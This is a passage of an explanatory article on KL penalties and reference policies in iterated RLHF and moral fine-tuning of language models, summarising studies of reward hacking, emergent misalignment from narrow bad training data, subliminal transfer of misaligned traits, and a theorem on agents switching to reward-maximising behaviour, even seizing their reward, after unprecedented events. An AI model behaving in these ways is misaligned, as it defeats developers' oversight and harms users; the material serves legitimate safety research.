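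Even an unbiased judge can cause drift if its errors vary from round to round. Suppose a coin flip decides which answer the reward favours by 0.5 in each round. With a fixed reference, the probability of "wrong" always ends a round at either 0.77 or 0.96. With a moving reference, the errors accumulate as a random walk. After 25 rounds the typical shift is 5 in log-odds, which is enough to reverse the verdict if the shift is away from "wrong".

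### Two recipes from 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic method for repeated preference training, which updated both the policy and the model of people's preferences roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the newest models and chose between pairs of replies, and their choices were used to train the next preference model. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply as worse.

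The preference model and the data changed weekly, but the reference probably did not. Bai and colleagues measured divergence from the policy's initial snapshot, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) say in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that Bai and colleagues restarted every round from the same supervised fine-tuned model. Crowdworkers still rated the models from the weekly training significantly higher. So a fixed reference can allow progress over several rounds, provided the reward improves.

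Later that year, Anthropic replaced people's judgments of harm with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to identify what was harmful in its reply and then to rewrite the reply. In the new version, the model described hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision with principles drawn at random from a short list, then used SFT to train a pretrained model on the final revisions.

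In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a model used the same kind of principle to choose one reply from each pair. A preference model was trained on these choices and on people's choices about helpfulness, and it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning started from the model trained on revisions, so that model was probably also the reference. This example shows why a developer might want to replace a reference. If the helpful-only model had been the reference, the penalty would have pulled the new model back towards recommending the app. With the model trained on revisions as the reference, the penalty helps preserve what that model learned from the critiques, including any mistakes in them.

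### Resetting the reference

Developers of reasoning models replaced the reference for a different reason. A fixed one eventually held up their training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, none of which concerned morality. They set β to only 0.0001, but found that the KL term could still come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates as training progressed.

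*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that standard training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps. Under the name ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), it describes a hard reset, which makes a recent copy of the trained model the new reference and clears the optimizer's accumulated state. One experiment used this kind of reset across eight successive runs. The starting model was the reference for the first run, and a later copy replaced it for the second. More resets followed, including two during the sixth and seventh runs.

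The NVIDIA researchers reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and sometimes after the divergence jumped. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a program can check whether the answers are still correct after the reset. In moral training, a jump in the divergence may mean that verdicts have changed, and a reset would return the measured divergence to zero when the developer should be investigating the cause of the jump.

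### Averaging the reference over time

A developer can also move the reference a little at every step. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) did this while training Google's Gemma 7B on conversation prompts to score well on a reward model of human preferences. The reference was an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights. At each step, the new reference was typically 99 percent the old reference and 1 percent the current policy.

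They also limited how far the starting point moved between rounds. At the end of each round, they merged two separately trained policies and moved the starting point only 30 percent of the way towards the merged model. The next round's average began at that new starting point.

The reward soon levelled off with a fixed reference and β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely through reward hacking. The averaged reference gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than either of these setups, and the trade-off kept improving over five rounds. In side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models, however, the gains stopped after the third round. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only near the original policy, so some of the later rise in reward may not have been real improvement.

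An average like this soon gives almost no weight to the first model. At 1 percent per step, versions of the policy from the latest 500 steps make up more than 99 percent of the average, and the first round alone lasted 9,000 steps.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, tried a slower average, updated every ten steps, for training on mathematics and on questions that require a search engine. The averaged reference alone raised the mean score on seven sets of search questions from 31.2 to 34.8 percent. Their equations also make it possible to work out how an averaged reference restrains a model. Suppose the reward pushes steadily in one direction with gradient g. Let α be the learning rate, η the share of its old value that the average keeps at each update, and λ the sensitivity of the divergence to movement in that direction. If the average updates at every step, the distance between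 the policy and its reference settles at a constant value, and from then on each step moves the policy by

αg · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ).

When η = 1, the reference is fixed and the policy stops moving. When η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy moves half as fast as it would without a penalty, but it keeps moving as long as the reward favors further change. Its divergence from the reference stays constant as it moves, so a flat KL curve does not show that the policy has stopped changing.

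Ramé and colleagues' 30 percent rule also slows drift but doesn't limit how far it can go. If moving 30 percent of the way in weights also meant moving 30 percent of the way in log-odds, the probability of "wrong" in the private messages example would be 0.67 after five rounds instead of 0.06, and it would still be falling.

### The case for each choice

Wolf and colleagues compared several approaches over four rounds. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters on general instructions and, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, used a larger reward model in place of human labellers. One approach restarted every round from the supervised fine-tuned model, which was also the reference. Another continued from the latest policy and penalized divergence from it. A third started each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies, and used that blend as the reference.

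Restarting was the most robust method. The version that continued from the latest policy exploited its reward model's flaws again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The blended version improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and it could not fix the worst runs.

The starting model changed along with the reference, so these results do not isolate the reference's effect. The penalty was also very weak, at β = 0.0001, so much of the damage probably came from starting a round from a policy that had already gone wrong and lost most of its variety. The results are stronger evidence against continuing from a damaged model than against using one as a reference, although a developer who continues from a damaged model will often use it as the reference too.

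For the ideal solution, a fixed reference limits how far a verdict can move, however many rounds are run. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.5, a verdict's log-odds can shift by at most 2 from the reference. If the reference gives "wrong" a probability of 0.90, training could lower it only to about 0.55. If the reference is replaced after each round, the limit of 2 applies to each round separately, so the total shift can grow with the number of rounds.

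A fixed reference can undo good changes made in earlier rounds. Suppose the first round corrects a mistaken verdict and the second gathers feedback only on other questions. The second round's reward then doesn't support the correction, so the optimal policy returns to the original verdict. A developer can prevent this by keeping the old feedback. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each round's reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, then restarting the policy from the first model. The reward still reflected earlier feedback, but training the reward model took more work each round.

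A moving reference keeps what the model learned in earlier rounds without that extra work. In the Bayesian reading, each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next, which is how a reasoner should treat independent evidence. If five separate panels of people each judged that reading a partner's messages was slightly more acceptable than the model had rated it, their effects on the model should accumulate. The same reasoning doesn't apply to five opinions from one AI judge, because they aren't independent. Whether a moving reference is justified therefore depends on how much new information each round adds.

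A developer could train against a moving reference and still record, after every round, how far the current model has diverged from the first and how its verdicts on a fixed set of moral cases have changed. Yuan and colleagues define drift relative to a single fixed model because step-to-step measurements have no common starting point. Keeping these records requires only a saved copy of the first model and some extra computation, and it would have revealed the reversal in the five-round example by the third round.

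### When the drifting model is also the judge

The calculations so far assume that changes in the model do not affect the reward. That was roughly true in Anthropic's weekly training, where crowdworkers supplied the preferences, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where the same outside model labelled the answers in every round. In a self-revising loop, the latest model writes the critiques, so a shift in its verdicts changes the next reward.

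Suppose the critiques in the running example still favour "permissible" by 0.5 at first. For each unit that the model's log-odds have already moved towards "permissible", they favour it by a further 0.1. After five rounds at β = 0.5, the probability of "wrong" is:

| | The judge never changes | The latest model is the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Moving reference | 0.06 | 0.005 |

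With a fixed reference, the probability of "wrong" settles at about 0.72, because each round passes on only a fifth of the earlier shift. It settles only because the judge responds weakly to the model's drift. If the critiques added 0.5 for each unit of drift instead of 0.1, every round would pass on all of the earlier shift through the reward. The probability would then go from 0.77 to 0.55 to 0.31, just as it does with a moving reference, even though the reference stayed fixed. With any stronger response, the drift would accelerate.

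A response that strong could occur if the latest model judged answers by the reward that the DPO formula derives from its own probabilities. The difference in reward between two answers would then grow by exactly β for each unit of drift, or 0.5 in this example. A scoring scale with a maximum would eventually stop the process, but perhaps only after the verdict had reversed.

A fixed reference therefore protects a self-revising loop reliably only if the judge is fixed too, or if enough of the feedback comes from outside. A fixed judge keeps its original biases, but they do not grow as the policy changes. Outside feedback can also improve the judging, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where later reward models came closer to the outside judge because it labelled fresh answers in each round. A model that judges itself has no outside standard to approach, so there is no particular reason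 to expect its verdicts to improve with more rounds.

### Training without a reference

Many developers of reasoning models now use no reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* cites four projects from 2025, including DAPO and DeepCoder, whose developers argue for removing the KL penalty because models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. The NVIDIA researchers think this argument often applies to base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. They kept a small penalty because their model could already reason coherently. Zhang and Ba also needed a β slightly above zero to keep training from collapsing when they updated all of a model's weights.

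Lambert explains why some of the 2026 recipes for agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) omit the penalty. GLM-5's developers omitted it because they wanted faster improvement. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

Lambert attributes instability in this kind of training more to a mismatch between two current versions of the policy than to distance from the first model. One version generates the answers and the other is trained on them. The version being trained may be some updates ahead, and it may run on different software that computes slightly different probabilities. Newer methods limit this mismatch. DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization) estimates how much the two versions differ at each token and excludes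 a token from the update if the difference is too large. The developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use similar filters.

These filters work much like a moving reference that trails the policy by a few updates, so they limit the size of each step but not the total distance the policy moves. That suits a reward that a program can check, because wrong answers keep scoring badly however far the model has moved. With a flawed moral reward, the filters would let the probability of "wrong" fall from 0.90 to 0.06, as long as it fell gradually.

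Some safety training still uses a reference. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to reasoning the models generated about unsafe requests, rewarding both refusal and the quality of the reasoning. To preserve helpfulness, they penalized divergence from an "old policy", giving a previously deployed model as an example. A developer who repeated this training for every release, using the latest deployed model as the old policy, would replace the reference each time.

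## Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct elsewhere

A developer who anchors a model on one set of prompts also needs to know how it behaves on all the others. Elcock and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics or programming changed refusals and other conduct by several percentage points. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can do far more damage. A model that learns to give faulty legal advice may also start giving hateful or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to law, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

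Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result and reports the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) separates emergent misalignment from weakened refusal. A model with weakened refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may suggest something harmful to someone who only said they were bored.

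The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. It can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this apparent cure depended largely on differences in response length.

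When emergent misalignment occurs, it resembles moral drift and appears on prompts absent from training. Researchers usually test for it by scoring open-ended answers rather than asking the model whether an act is wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence of the model's moral judgments.

### A penalty applied only to the training data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents this spread. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. The penalty, with a weight of 0.1, compared the token probabilities of the model being trained with the original model's, but only on the fine-tuning examples.

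The researchers then asked each model eight general questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on the first and above 50 on the second. They also tested the models on held-out questions from the domain they had trained on. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

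| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Trained domain, no penalty | Trained domain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The original model gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08 percent of the time. With the penalty, fine-tuning produced about nine tenths fewer misaligned answers to those questions, although the penalty was never applied to general questions during training. Incoherent answers also became rarer, so the penalty wasn't turning bad answers into nonsense. A model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. After legal training, 40.83 percent of its answers were misaligned without the penalty and 5.83 percent with it.

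Each score comes from a single run. The paper's sweep over penalty strengths gives 2.96 percent for the legal model at the same setting, not 2.21, but differences of that size are small compared with the fall from 25 percent. So there is good evidence that an output anchor can protect conduct outside the data on which a developer applies it. Elcock and colleagues' results also support this, but their effects were smaller and their penalty had less to prevent.

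It is less clear why the protection reaches so far. A penalty computed only on legal answers may not distinguish a model that is bad only at law from one that is bad at everything. It may work mainly by stopping the model from learning the bad answers thoroughly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment usually grows as the loss on the narrow training data falls. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere.

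The in-domain results fit this explanation only partly. With a weight of 0.03, the medical model gave as many bad medical answers as it did without a penalty, about 52 percent, yet its misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75 to 10.25 percent. That looks selective. (The share of bad medical answers may also have levelled off while the model was still less sure of them.)

Comparing answer percentages exaggerates the penalty's selectivity, because the same shift in log-odds changes a rare answer's share by a larger factor than a common one's. Measured in log-odds, the penalty at 0.1 removed about half of the change that medical training caused on general questions, but only a tenth of the change on medical questions. For code, the figures were about 60 and 30 percent. For security advice they were 47 and 45 percent, so the penalty seems not to have been selective there. These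 shares are rough because the original model's rates are very low.

If the penalty works largely by limiting how much the model learns, early stopping might work as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they develop broad misalignment, so a developer could stop training in between. Kaczér and colleagues did not include early stopping in their comparison.

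### Learning a meaning that contradicts the old one

Kaczér and colleagues also measured what the penalty prevents a model from learning in harmless training. They built an arithmetic task in which the operator symbols change meaning. In the easiest altered version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Two harder versions reassign more of the symbols.

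| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard symbols | 40.82 | 37.00 | 48.20 |
| "+" and "×" swapped | 0.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 |
| Second altered version | 1.00 | 34.30 | 1.00 |
| Third altered version | 0.00 | 37.68 | 0.00 |
| Faroese questions | 0.00 | 41.60 | 44.55 |

The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. On all three altered versions, the penalized model did no better than the original. Yet the same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The difference probably arose because the original model's predictions were uncertain for Faroese and almost certain for "+". A low starting score doesn't explain it, since the original model scored zero on Faroese too.

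The formula accounts for only part of the failure. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million. With a weight of 0.1, the best compromise between imitating the example and staying close to the original gives that token a probability of about 0.69. If a worked solution contains four such tokens, the chance of getting them all right is about 0.22, well above zero. Either the original model gave these tokens a probability far below one in a million, or training ended long before it reached the best compromise. In the second case, longer training might have taught the model the new symbols.

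A stronger penalty also does more to limit improvement on the trained task. In a reinforcement learning experiment on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty, and to 87.7 percent with β = 0.1. With β = 1, it fell below its starting score, to 61.3 percent.

A KL penalty need not freeze moral concepts in the same way. Suppose a developer decides that "cruelty" should cover the treatment of fish, and the reference model usually denies that it does. This change is much smaller than swapping the meanings of "plus" and "times", because most old uses of the word survive. Torturing a dog, for example, is still cruel. The reference model's training data also includes arguments for the wider meaning, so the model may already give the new verdict one time in a hundred. By the calculation above, that is enough for the ideal penalized model to give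 the new verdict more than 99 percent of the time.

The arithmetic result is a closer parallel for a moral idea that hardly anyone has expressed yet. A model trained only on text from 1950 would rarely have described a manager's unwanted advances as sexual harassment, because people did not yet use the term. Teaching it the concept would mean raising the probability of words it almost never produced in that setting. Some of the most important moral changes may be of this kind, and the penalty would resist them most. (How far it resists the correction of ordinary moral errors is a separate question.)

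The comparison with moral concepts is still limited. The new arithmetic was arbitrary, whereas a change in a moral concept usually comes with reasons that connect it to things the model already accepts. Exact-match scoring also gives no credit for partial learning, but a rise in a moral verdict's probability from 1 percent to 40 percent can matter a great deal. The study did not test moral concepts, and the contrast with Faroese suggests measuring the reference policy's confidence in the old meaning before assuming that the penalty will block the new one.

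### Other ways to limit the spread

The researchers compared the penalty with several alternatives. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on bad legal advice, in percentages of answers:

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.29 | 22.67 | 22.73 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
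| Anchoring internal features | 26.75 | 19.92 | 22.03 |
| Adding an "evil" direction in training | 1.00 | 5.67 | 3.93 |
| Prompting for evil in training | 16.46 | 13.63 | 18.07 |
| Mixing in random benign data | 2.33 | 19.97 | 21.20 |
| Mixing in selected benign data | 0.79 | 15.02 | 21.73 |

Feature anchoring penalizes changes in a model's activations instead of its outputs. Kaczér and colleagues used LDIFS, which adds up the squared differences from the original model's activations at every fifth layer. It made almost no difference, even when they varied its strength a hundredfold.

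Anchoring selected features can still work. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) anchored only 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the original model with a misaligned copy to find features that had changed, then kept those that could produce misalignment in the original when strengthened and reduce it in the copy when reversed. During training, they penalized movement of these features only in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, this cut emergent misalignment by 93 percent and reduced learning of the narrow task by about 4 percent, a better trade-off than they got from a KL penalty. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not help, so a developer seems to need to know which features matter, and finding them here required a misaligned copy of the model.

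With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong constraint. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the newly misaligned model and found new features in the same layer that could also steer it towards misalignment, so the model had apparently learned the same behaviour through different features. A penalty on outputs is harder to get around in this way on the prompts where a developer applies it, because a bad answer there raises the divergence however the model produces it.

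Two other methods steer the model toward bad behaviour during training so that its weights need to change less. One adds an "evil" vector to the activations. This vector is the model's average activations when told to be evil minus its average activations when told to be helpful. The other method tells the model in its system prompt that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The vector worked very well against emergent misalignment, but in the mathematics experiment it left accuracy at 66 percent at low strength and reduced it to 38 percent at high strength.

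Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing selected data into the training set works best overall. They scored harmless question-and-answer pairs by how much less probable the answer was under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned one, removed refusals, and added the top-scoring pairs. Adding 5 percent more data cut emergent misalignment by about 94 percent on average. The models also learned the altered arithmetic about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning.

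Their ranking depends partly on what they wanted. They imagined a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, so they saw the KL penalty's suppression of the bad legal advice as a drawback. A developer who had accidentally trained on faulty moral feedback would see it as a benefit. The ranking also changed with model size. After medical training, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 7.89 percent misaligned answers with 5 percent selected data added, and 2.50 percent with the KL penalty. Adding more data reversed that order.

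Data selection also needs deliberately misaligned models as examples of what can go wrong. These can come from a different domain, since models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice helped select data that protected against insecure code. But moral drift can be harder to recognize than malice. If a model slowly became too forgiving of small deceptions, its developer would have had no reason to build a misaligned model of that kind in advance. A KL penalty doesn't require the developer to guess how the model will drift, because it discourages every change in the model's outputs on the training prompts.

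### What happens when the penalty stops

Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a KL penalty can keep bad behaviour within its narrow domain. But as Kaczér and colleagues describe the result, misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment requires a smaller change to a model's weights than misalignment in one domain, and is more stable. The penalty keeps the misalignment narrow, and when it is removed, training moves the model towards general misalignment.

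A developer might use a KL penalty during moral training and then omit it from a later round on, say, customer service, because that round has no moral content. If the later data pushes the model even modestly in the wrong direction, the earlier penalty may offer little protection.

Another experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty that is strong early in training and then falls to zero. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher model told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

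The researchers kept the penalty's weight at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then lowered it steadily to zero. They put the reference first in the divergence, the reverse of the usual order. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems, ordinary training raised the students' probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points under the fading penalty. The students' gains in mathematics were almost the same, at 23.0 and 22.2 points respectively.

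Timing mattered more clearly in a test with French. The teacher wrote its mathematics solutions in French, and the researchers then asked the student questions in English:

| Penalty | Replies in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Strong at first, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

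Before training, the student replied in French 5.5 percent of the time by the same measure and solved 29.3 percent of the problems. Applying a penalty during only the first of three passes through the data blocked almost all of the unwanted French.

The protection may have lasted here, but not in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, because the training data differed. Bad legal answers show the unwanted behaviour openly and keep pushing the model towards it throughout training. In the French and animal experiments, the student could learn the mathematics without adopting the trait, and after that the data may have done little to push it further. This explanation is a guess, since Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They also tried to pass on misalignment this way but could not do so reliably, and they say their results offer no insight into traits that matter for safety.

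Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, did pass on misalignment. After training on number sequences from a malicious teacher, their Qwen student gave misaligned answers 29.55 percent of the time. Constraining movement along the measured direction associated with the trait cut this to 6.45 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty could match that reduction only by losing about 12 points of accuracy. They do not report a version of the KL penalty that fades.

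These experiments matter for self-revising loops because the model that writes the training data usually shares a starting point with the model trained on it. Liu and colleagues found that hidden traits passed more weakly from teacher to student when the two were built on different base models. A developer could therefore remove every mention of deception from the data and still pass on a tolerance for it, and reading the examples would not reveal the problem.

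### Good conduct can spread too

Narrow training can also improve conduct elsewhere. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a version of Mistral-7B that gave unsafe answers to more than 90 percent of the harmful requests in their tests. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 revised answers to requests about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the answers to follow one of four written constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics or deference to humans. On a general safety test, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points even for the least improved copy.

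The copies also took on something of the ethical theory behind their training. The researchers asked them whether they would endorse statements such as one about having a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the reverse. The results for deference were less clear, and the original model already leaned towards virtue ethics. (Whether a theory acquired in this way guides a model well in unprecedented situations is another matter.)

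All four constitutions would usually lead the model to refuse when someone asks how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. They differ mostly in the reasons for refusing, and those reasons seem to have been enough to shift the model's general views on rules and consequences. A developer who wanted only better refusals could therefore change the model's ethical outlook unintentionally. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, which would probably have limited both this side effect and the improvement in safety.

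## Rare and novel moral cases

Developers usually track an anchored model by averages, which can hide a complete reversal on a rare kind of question. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks whether a family may sell a dead relative's organs, and training lowers the probability of "wrong" on those prompts from 0.99 to 0.01. The KL divergence on those prompts is 0.98 × log 99, or about 4.5 nats. This adds 0.00045 nats to the average over all prompts, less than if the probability of every verdict had fallen from 0.90 to 0.89.

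Such a change uses very little of a KL budget. A budget of 0.05 nats per prompt leaves room to reverse the verdicts on 111 equally rare kinds of dilemma, as long as nothing else changes. Monitoring may also miss the change. If a developer estimates the average KL from 1,000 random prompts, there is only a 10 percent chance that any of them is about selling organs. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 prompts.

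With a fixed β, though, rarity does not loosen the anchor. The objective averages reward minus penalty over all prompts, so a dilemma's rarity shrinks both by the same factor. In the ideal solution, a reward advantage of 9.2 × β for the opposite answer lowers the probability of "wrong" from 0.99 to 0.01, whether the dilemma makes up one prompt in 10,000 or all of them. A KL budget also implies a single β for common and rare prompts, but the developer doesn't choose it. If changing the answers to common prompts gains little reward, those prompts use little of the budget and the implied β is low, so rare verdicts are weakly anchored.

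The ideal solution also assumes that training covers every prompt. A run that samples 5,000 prompts has a 61 percent chance of never including the organ question. In that case, neither the reward nor the penalty acts directly on the verdict, which depends instead on how changes on other prompts generalize. This generalization can help. Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty on narrow training data prevented most of the emergent misalignment on unrelated questions. But their test questions were ordinary, and the protection may not extend to dilemmas unlike anything in the data.

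### Limits on single prompts

One way to address the problem with averages is to set a separate limit for each training example. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, compared this with a fixed penalty and with a limit on the average. Their method gives each example its own penalty weight, which rises as long as the example violates its limit. They worked with small language models, and their limits concerned refusals, software tool use and the ranking of search results, not KL divergence or moral verdicts.

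In the refusal task, the average violation among the worst 5 percent of test prompts was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.09 with separate limits. The model with separate limits refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5 percent on a measure of helpfulness, while other methods lost 9 percent to reach the same refusal rate. In the ranking task, a stronger fixed penalty or a tighter limit on the average reduced the average violation but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

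A developer could apply the same method to KL divergence. In the organ example, a limit of 1 nat on every prompt would keep the probability of "wrong" above about 0.64. The limit would apply only to training prompts, so the developer would still need to include the rare dilemma in the training set.

### Closeness to an imitation

A KL penalty can also fail on a rare case because the reference policy is a poor guide to it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) distinguish the reference policy from the "trusted policy", the behaviour of people whom the developer trusts to avoid certain bad outcomes. The developer wants to keep the model close to the trusted policy, but the only reference available is a model trained to imitate those people. For moral verdicts, the trusted policy might be the judgments of a group of careful people, and the reference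 a model trained partly on what such people wrote.

A trained policy can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people being imitated. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart, but KL divergence does not. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which a trusted coin never lands heads and its imitation lands heads 1 percent of the time. KL(trusted‖imitation) is then only 0.01 nats. If the trained coin is an exact copy of the imitation, KL(trained‖imitation) is zero, yet KL(trained‖trusted) is infinite because the trained coin sometimes lands heads, an outcome the trusted coin never produces.

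Imitation learning tends to leave gaps of this kind. It minimizes the KL divergence with the trusted policy as the first argument, which hardly penalizes a model for giving a little probability to things the trusted people would never do. If they would never approve of selling the organs of a person who had refused permission, an imitation that approved 1 percent of the time would still count as excellent. Further training could then raise that 1 percent to 50 percent at a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitation.

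### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues then ask how much a KL penalty restrains a capable agent in an unprecedented situation. Their reference policy imitates people using Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning that no computer could run exactly. It considers every computer program that might predict people's actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what people do.

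An event, in the theorem, is any condition on the history so far that a program can check. It is unprecedented if it has never happened before. K(·) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, so K(E) is small if the event E has a simple description. U is the utility function that the agent maximizes, such as the sum of its rewards. The theorem considers an unprecedented event E and any target v below the best expected utility available from that point on. It states that some policy π achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator satisfies

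KL(π‖π_ref) < Δ · log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d.

Here p is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that ties the parts together. (The published statement divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. That gives a looser bound, which is also true.)

The proof builds the policy directly. It starts with any program that predicts people's actions and constructs a second program that copies the first until E happens, then searches for high-utility actions and takes them. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so evidence before then cannot change the ratio of their weights.

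The same construction works for every program the learner considers, so the imitator puts at least a 2^−Δ share of its total weight on the prediction that people will start maximizing utility after E. It therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the utility-maximizing policy gives it. This means the logarithm of the utility-maximizing policy's probability divided by the imitator's is at most Δ·log 2. The KL divergence is an average of such logarithms, so it is also at most Δ·log 2.

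The proof depends on the imitator's uncertainty. What people did before E doesn't show what they would do after it, so a careful imitator can't rule out much, least of all behaviour with a short description. An optimizer can raise the small probability the imitator leaves on such behaviour to near-certainty. The imitator may therefore allow behaviour that none of the people it learned from would ever show.

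How much this matters depends on Δ. The switch would add at most 14 nats if Δ were 20 bits, and at most 693 nats if it were 1,000 bits. The larger figure is far above any budget a developer would set for one conversation, but the bound covers all of the agent's remaining actions. Over a million actions, 693 nats averages less than 0.001 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small without giving a figure, and they admit that the third term, K(v·p), is hard to interpret.

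The agent can imitate the reference exactly, using none of its divergence budget, and switch to different behavior when something simple and unprecedented happens. This is possible because its total divergence is the divergence up to a given time plus the expected divergence afterwards. Training the imitator on more data helps surprisingly little. The amount of data does not appear in the bound and matters only because simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that each round number of steps, such as a billion, is new when the agent reaches it and has a very short description.

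The theorem is worrying only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, because a capable agent might reach it by taking control of its own reward. A moral reward raises a less dramatic concern, which is that policies that score very highly on a flawed reward often do badly by the true standard, as Gao and colleagues' curves showed.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference policy for the teacher. After each reply, a second model scored how positive the student sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

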